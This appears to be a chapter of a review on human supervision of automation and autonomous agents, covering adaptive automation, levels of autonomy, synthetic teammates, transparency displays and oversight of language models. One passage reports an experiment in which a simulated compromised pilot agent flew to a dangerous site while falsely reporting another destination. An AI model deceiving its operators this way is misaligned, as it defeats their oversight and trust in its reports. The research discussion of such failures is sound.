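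A *yoked* control solves this problem. Each person in the control group receives automation at the same times as a person in the experimental group. Both groups have the same amount of automation and the same number of switches, but the switches depend on the person's own state only in the experimental group.

In a 2003 experiment by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues, participants did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. For one group, the switches followed an index of engagement calculated from each person's own EEG. A yoked group received switches based on other people's EEGs, and a third group received random switches. The people whose own EEG controlled the switching tracked better and had a lower workload than the other two groups.

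This is good evidence that timing matters, at least in a simple laboratory task, but it does not show that brain activity is the best trigger. A yoked system may return the task at a particularly bad moment, so it is easier to outperform than a sensible fixed schedule. In 2006 Nathan Bailey and colleagues compared an EEG-based system with one that let people switch the automation themselves, and found lower workload with the EEG-based system. But they tested the two systems in separate experiments, so differences between the participants could have contributed. Skilled operators can also anticipate their workload, an ability that this kind of laboratory task hardly tests. A pilot who knows that the next ten minutes will be busy can hand over a task before any sign of strain appears in the EEG.

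## How an agent's autonomy and explanations change the operator's behaviour

In the adaptive-automation experiments, the computer helped at different times but did each task the same way. An autonomous agent also chooses how to do the task, and its choices depend on what the operator has told it. Suppose two operators direct identical search aircraft. One sends an aircraft north, where it finds a convoy and stays to photograph it. The other sends one south, where it finds nothing and runs low on fuel. Ten minutes later the operators have different problems, and an experimenter can't easily separate their skill from the situation each happened to reach.

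Experimenters can keep the situations that participants face fairly similar. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, did this with simulated kitchen robots that had learned to handle objects by imitating human demonstrations. If a robot failed to complete an action within 30 seconds, the program returned its arm to the starting position and put the object back within reach. The program also ignored impossible commands, such as putting down a dish the robot had never picked up. Participants therefore faced similar tasks, but they never had to clear up after a failed attempt, which is a large part of supervising a real robot.

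One operator may also supervise several agents with different strengths. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) gave each participant four simulated aircraft and changed which aircraft made the errors from one mission to the next. This kept one bad aircraft from dominating the results, but it also prevented participants from learning which aircraft to check, as an operator who worked with the same four for months probably would.

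People may talk to an agent, make allowances for it or expect it to know what they need, so experimenters have to consider what participants believe about the agent.

### A person playing the agent

In the *Wizard of Oz* technique, a hidden person plays the agent while participants believe they are working with a machine. Psychologists can use it to study agents that nobody can build yet, and the hidden person can misunderstand a message exactly when planned. Cooke adds that the technique lets concerns about teamwork guide the agent's development.

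The main drawback of having a hidden person play the agent is that people are inconsistent. The person gets tired, improves with practice and may unintentionally help a struggling team, especially if they know what the experimenter hopes to find. They also understand language in ways that the finished agent might not, so the results may not apply to it. A script and a restricted vocabulary reduce these problems.

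The technique can also show how merely believing that a teammate is artificial changes people's behaviour. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments with a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies it, and a photographer takes pictures of the targets. They communicate by text, and each needs information from the others.

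In the first experiment, each of the 20 teams had a randomly chosen participant as its pilot. Without the pilot's knowledge, the experimenters told the navigator and photographer in ten of the teams that the pilot was a synthetic agent. These teams planned less and photographed targets less efficiently than the other ten. They also gave the pilot more suggestions, liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload.

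Demir, McNeese and Cooke infer that merely believing the pilot was not human made planning harder. However, members of the other ten teams had all met while signing their consent forms, whereas the navigator and photographer in the "synthetic" teams never saw their pilot. These two might have planned less with any pilot they had not met. A better comparison would keep the pilot out of sight of both groups and tell only one group that it was a machine.

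*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes a comparison of this kind, in which some teams believed the third member was a person in a remote location and others believed it was an agent. In preliminary observations, people ignored the supposed agent more and sent it terser messages. This suggests that the belief matters, although it is hard to see why people would ignore an agent more and also give it more suggestions.

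### Four aircraft at four levels of autonomy

Rebensky and colleagues tested 41 people, most of whom had little or no experience with drones. In each five-minute mission, four aircraft flew themselves over a desert town and photographed possible targets. The participant made sure each target had the right label (friendly, enemy or neutral), looked for targets the aircraft had missed, and finally chose the safest route for a convoy. Everyone worked at all four levels of autonomy, in counterbalanced order.

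| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did with each label | Nothing | Suggested one | Selected one for the person to confirm | Entered one, which the person could change |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

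Only the labelling was manual in the manual condition, because the aircraft still flew and searched by themselves. "Veto" is also an imprecise name, because the agents entered their labels without waiting for an objection.

People performed better and had lower workload and distress in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. Manual and advice did not differ significantly from each other, nor did consent and veto. Advice and consent gave people the same information about each target. The main difference was that consent also filled in the menu, which saved a step for each of about 24 targets, or roughly one every 12 seconds. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from less clicking, and it might not appear in a slower mission.

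Participants added little to the agents' accuracy. In each mission the agents missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two more, so the score in the veto condition would have been about 85 per cent if the participant had done nothing. The actual score was 88.5 per cent, which means that participants corrected about one of the four errors on average.

Rebensky and colleagues favour consent because they think it reduced workload while keeping people involved. As autonomy increased, more participants left wrong labels uncorrected, and participants found the fewest missed targets with veto. But Rebensky and colleagues report no significance tests for these patterns, and the results on corrected labels favour advice over consent. The numbers of wrong routes are too small to show a difference, since even the largest gap, four people against none, would not be significant (p = 0.125). The experiment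 gives good evidence for choosing consent over advice in a hurried labelling task, but only weak evidence that consent is safer than veto.

Autonomy had no significant effect on trust ratings (p = 0.26). The agents were equally reliable at every level of autonomy, and the experimenters had told participants to expect about one error in ten, so participants had little reason to change how much they trusted the agents. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people who gave extreme trust ratings or took unusually many photographs by hand, which could have hidden some of the variation in trust.

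The researchers counted photographs taken by hand as a sign of distrust. People took the most when given advice, and the number did differ between the levels (p = 0.039), although the combined test of trust and photographs narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). But the number of photographs is a doubtful measure of distrust, because looking for missed targets was part of the job. People might also take more photographs because they had more time.

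### Flying with a synthetic pilot

In the second experiment that Demir, McNeese and Cooke summarise, a real program flew the aircraft for ten teams. Its developers built it with ACT-R, a framework for computer models of human thinking. It could handle only limited English, and an ambiguous message could confuse it or make it malfunction. Ten other teams had a novice human pilot, and another ten had an experimenter as pilot, who followed a script and asked teammates for information at the right times.

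The researchers classified messages as *pushing* information, which means offering it before anyone asks, or *pulling* it, which means asking for it. They also measured how far each team's communication repeated itself. They divided a 40-minute mission into minutes and recorded whether each of the three members sent a message in each one. Two minutes match if the same members were active and the same members were silent in both. If minutes 3, 4 and 5 match minutes 20, 21 and 22 in order, those three matches form a run. The measure, called *determinism*, is:

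determinism = matches that belong to runs / all matches

If 100 pairs of minutes match and 46 of them belong to runs, determinism is 46 per cent. A high value means the team kept repeating the same sequences of communication.

Teams with the synthetic pilot had the most stable communication and asked for more information than they volunteered. They photographed targets less efficiently than teams with a novice pilot, but performed the same overall and overcame as many unexpected problems. Teams with the experimenter as pilot did best on all three measures. Their communication was moderately stable, and Demir, McNeese and Cooke conclude that moderate stability helps a team adapt.

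The experimenter's expertise is a simpler explanation. A pilot who knows the task and asks good questions at the right time would improve performance and also give the conversation a regular pattern, even if the pattern itself had no effect on performance. Determinism also counts silence as repetition. In the researchers' example, the synthetic team's high value came partly from a stretch when nobody sent anything, so a "rigid" team may just be a quiet one. No particular value identifies the ideal, either. In the first experiment, a team with 46 per cent determinism was an example of human teams' less predictable communication, while in the second, a team with 47 per cent was an example of the desirable middle.

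On the unexpected problems in this experiment, teams with the synthetic pilot did as well as teams of novices, and *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports the same result. The synthetic pilot was worse than a skilled colleague, which matters if it is going to replace one. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of earlier research, suggests that teams with agents have a rigidity that human teams lack, and links their poorer awareness to agents that fail to anticipate what others need. That goes too far for the unexpected problems here, since the all-human teams of novices did no better.

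In the third experiment, 20 teams faced failures over ten missions while a trained experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot's limited vocabulary. People worked around missing display information but often gave up when the pilot failed to understand them. With practice, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures. Unless the later failures were harder, people did not learn from experience how to handle a teammate that misunderstood them, and they may have learned to stop trying.

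The last mission included a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew to a dangerous site while claiming to be going elsewhere. Teams handled this badly. A false report from an agent is probably harder to detect than a blank display, because people have to compare the report with where the aircraft is going. But the attack happened only once, near the end of the busiest mission, so workload and fatigue could also have contributed.

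### What people do with an agent's explanations

An operator who can see an agent's plan might notice a mistake before the agent acts on it. But reading the plan takes time and may distract the operator from the process itself.

The best-known scheme for designing such displays, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, has three levels. The first shows what the agent is doing and its goal. The second adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcome it predicts, often with the uncertainty of that prediction. If an aircraft changes course, for example, the first level might show the new route, the second the storm that prompted it, and the third the later arrival time.

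van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experimental studies of transparency. They grouped the studies by what participants had to do:

| Participant's job | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Usually better decisions about which to accept, with no change in workload; mixed effects on speed |
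| Supervise the agent and intervene | 5 | Mostly better performance; workload usually lower or unchanged |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | No clear pattern, and little evidence about performance |

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. In one of them, people looked at the display for longer, which shows that they processed more information but not that they were overloaded.

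This pattern is encouraging, but it comes from counting results, because the studies reported them too inconsistently to combine into an average effect. Twelve of the 17 studies tested people who were not experts in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The studies also added information cumulatively, so if the fullest display helped, we can't tell which part of it was responsible. If an agent justifies its choice of vehicle by showing each vehicle's travel time, the operator can use those times to work out the best choice, and so benefit from better data whether or not they understand the agent.

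Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, are more critical of the three-level model. They found that researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different displays, so experiments that claimed to test the same level might not have. They also describe the effects on situation awareness as weak, and want more experiments to include a baseline without the transparency display.

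Extra information can also make people less careful. Wright (2016) had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles and change its route with help from an agent. Showing the agent's reasoning did not raise their workload, but additional ambiguous information encouraged complacency. Someone who can't work out what a detail means may find it easier to accept the agent's recommendation.

Designers can also explain an aid before the work starts. Before a simplified ship-collision task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) told some people which features of the situation an imperfect aid used to make its recommendations. This explanation took up no space on the screen, and people who received it followed the aid more often and performed better. However, following an aid more often only helps while the aid is usually right.

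### Explaining a valve and explaining an agent

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency with licensed crews in three full-scope nuclear simulator experiments. The first two examined automation of individual components, such as a controller that regulates pressure or an interlock that blocks an unsafe action. In the first, displays showed automatic activity beside the relevant equipment, and separate ones gave more detail about controllers and programs. In the second, crews received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

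According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, operators in these experiments found the task less complex, responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and achieved more of their goals. They rated their situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as identifying it.

The third experiment was the 2009 study described earlier, in which automation took the plant from a cold start to half power. Two extra displays showed which step the agent was carrying out, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Without them, operators had to infer the agent's progress from the plant's readings. The displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload or success in reaching goals. Operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks.

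Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that a principle that works for components will also work for agents. The result fits that warning, but the third experiment differed from the first two in several ways besides the kind of automation.

Operators may have detected fewer deviations because the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant, and van de Merwe and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Operators did not report a higher workload, but people can look in the wrong place without feeling busier. Separate displays can't be the whole explanation, because the first experiment also had some and transparency helped there. A display about one controller may be easier to ignore until it is needed than a running account of everything an agent is doing.

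The operators may also have had too little experience to use the information. Jamieson and Skraaning say the operators were unfamiliar with automation that took control of the whole plant. They did know how a plant starts up, so they may have got most of what they needed from the ordinary readings. The displays also seem to have listed the agent's actions more than its reasons, and reasons are what improved awareness in the second experiment.

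The third experiment varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity as well as transparency. With so many changes at once, the experimenters could easily have missed a modest benefit from transparency. But this can't explain the fall in detection, which is the best evidence that the displays did some harm.

A better test would compare the two kinds of automation with the same crews, showing the explanation beside the plant readings in some sessions and on a separate screen in others. If the separate screen hurt performance with both kinds, the explanation's position would be the cause. Skraaning and Jamieson's warning would have much stronger support if the agent's explanations failed to help in either position.

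Showing operators less of what automation is doing is sometimes the better design. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid without telling the driver how. Drivers rarely have to take over from it. Skraaning and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers treated MCAS as a system that pilots would never need to deal with and left it out of the flight manual. But pilots had to counteract MCAS when its sensor failed.

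### Should people call an agent a teammate?

Cooke defines a team as a system whose members share a goal and depend on each other to varying degrees. The synthetic pilot fits this definition because it needed the navigator's route and the photographer needed it to fly at the right height. Because the researchers thought of the agent as a teammate, they studied the messages between members and found a fault that a test of its flying would have missed. The agent could identify what information it needed but was slow to identify what its teammates needed. Demir, McNeese and Cooke therefore want developers to train agents in teamwork as well as in their own tasks.

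The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is among those who reject the word "teammate" for agents. He argues that it encourages designers to imitate people instead of building tools that people can control, and that it obscures who is responsible. Unlike a human teammate, an agent can't accept blame or learn from being blamed, so the operator and the designer have to do both. The word may also raise people's expectations of agents, which were already so high in the aircraft experiments that some participants blamed themselves for the synthetic pilot's mistakes.

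Some systems that researchers describe as teams closely resemble supervisory control. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes a US Air Force system called IMPACT, in which one person directs many uncrewed vehicles by choosing a "play", as a sports coach does. Agents work out which vehicles should do what, and the operator can change any part of the play at any time.

None of these experiments tests whether calling an agent a teammate affects behaviour. The first aircraft experiment compared a supposed machine with a person, and did not vary whether the machine was called a teammate or a tool. Rebensky and colleagues asked how actively the team worked to coordinate, and the average answers stayed between 3.21 and 3.38 out of 4 at every level of autonomy, so agents that did more of the work did not seem more cooperative. An experimenter could test the label by giving two groups the same agent, describing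 it as a teammate to one and as a planning tool to the other, and counting how many of its errors each group caught. Until someone does this, the idea of a teammate seems useful for designers deciding what an agent should communicate, but there is little reason to use the word when training operators.

### Learning agents and language models

Douglas and colleagues' kitchen experiment is one of the few recent studies to compare levels of autonomy with agents that learned their skills. Thirty healthy adults directed simulated robots with eye movements and brain signals, through a system intended for people with severe paralysis. At the lowest level of autonomy, they steered the robot and chose each action. At the middle level, they picked a destination and the robot drove there. At the highest level, they chose a food or drink and the robot did everything else.

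People rated full automation best for workload, ease of use and speed. The lowest level of automation was worst for performance, ease of use and feeling in control of the action. At the middle level, performance was as good as under full automation, and people felt similarly in control.

However, the levels differed in how they handled failed grasps as well as in autonomy. People at the lowest level had to repeat their commands, the robot at the middle level tried once more by itself, and the fully automated robot kept trying. The system also often misread brain signals, so levels that required fewer commands had fewer chances for error. With a reliable joystick, the same people might have found the lowest level much less frustrating.

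*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* compared robot teammates that had learned by trial and error with one that followed fixed rules. Participants in this 2026 experiment rated their trust in the best learned agent at an average of 3.54 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 for the rule-based one, and reported a lower workload with it. But a second learned agent produced the highest workload of the three. People seem to have responded to what each agent did, and a designer can't predict how hard an agent will be to work with just from knowing that it learned its behaviour.

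In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a robot swarm through a language model, which helped turn their requests into sequences of subtasks. The volunteers' heart rate and skin response stayed fairly steady when the robots could carry out a plan immediately, and rose when a plan failed and the volunteers had to go back to the language model. The rise may reflect the stress of the failure, but the effort of giving new instructions could also raise both signals, even if nothing had gone wrong.

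Directing a swarm resembles supervisory control, because the operator sets goals and steps in when a plan fails. The kitchen task resembles it less, because a dish stays on the counter while its user thinks. The pressure in a reactor keeps changing while an operator works out what the agent is doing, and neither experiment can show how quickly someone could take over a process like that.

Much of the supervision of language models happens after the fact. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections mattered. This field study had no comparison group, and the tutors read each conversation after it had ended, so they could not stop a bad answer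 from reaching the student. A control-room operator has to act before the harm is done but, unlike the tutors, has a panel reading that shows whether the action worked.
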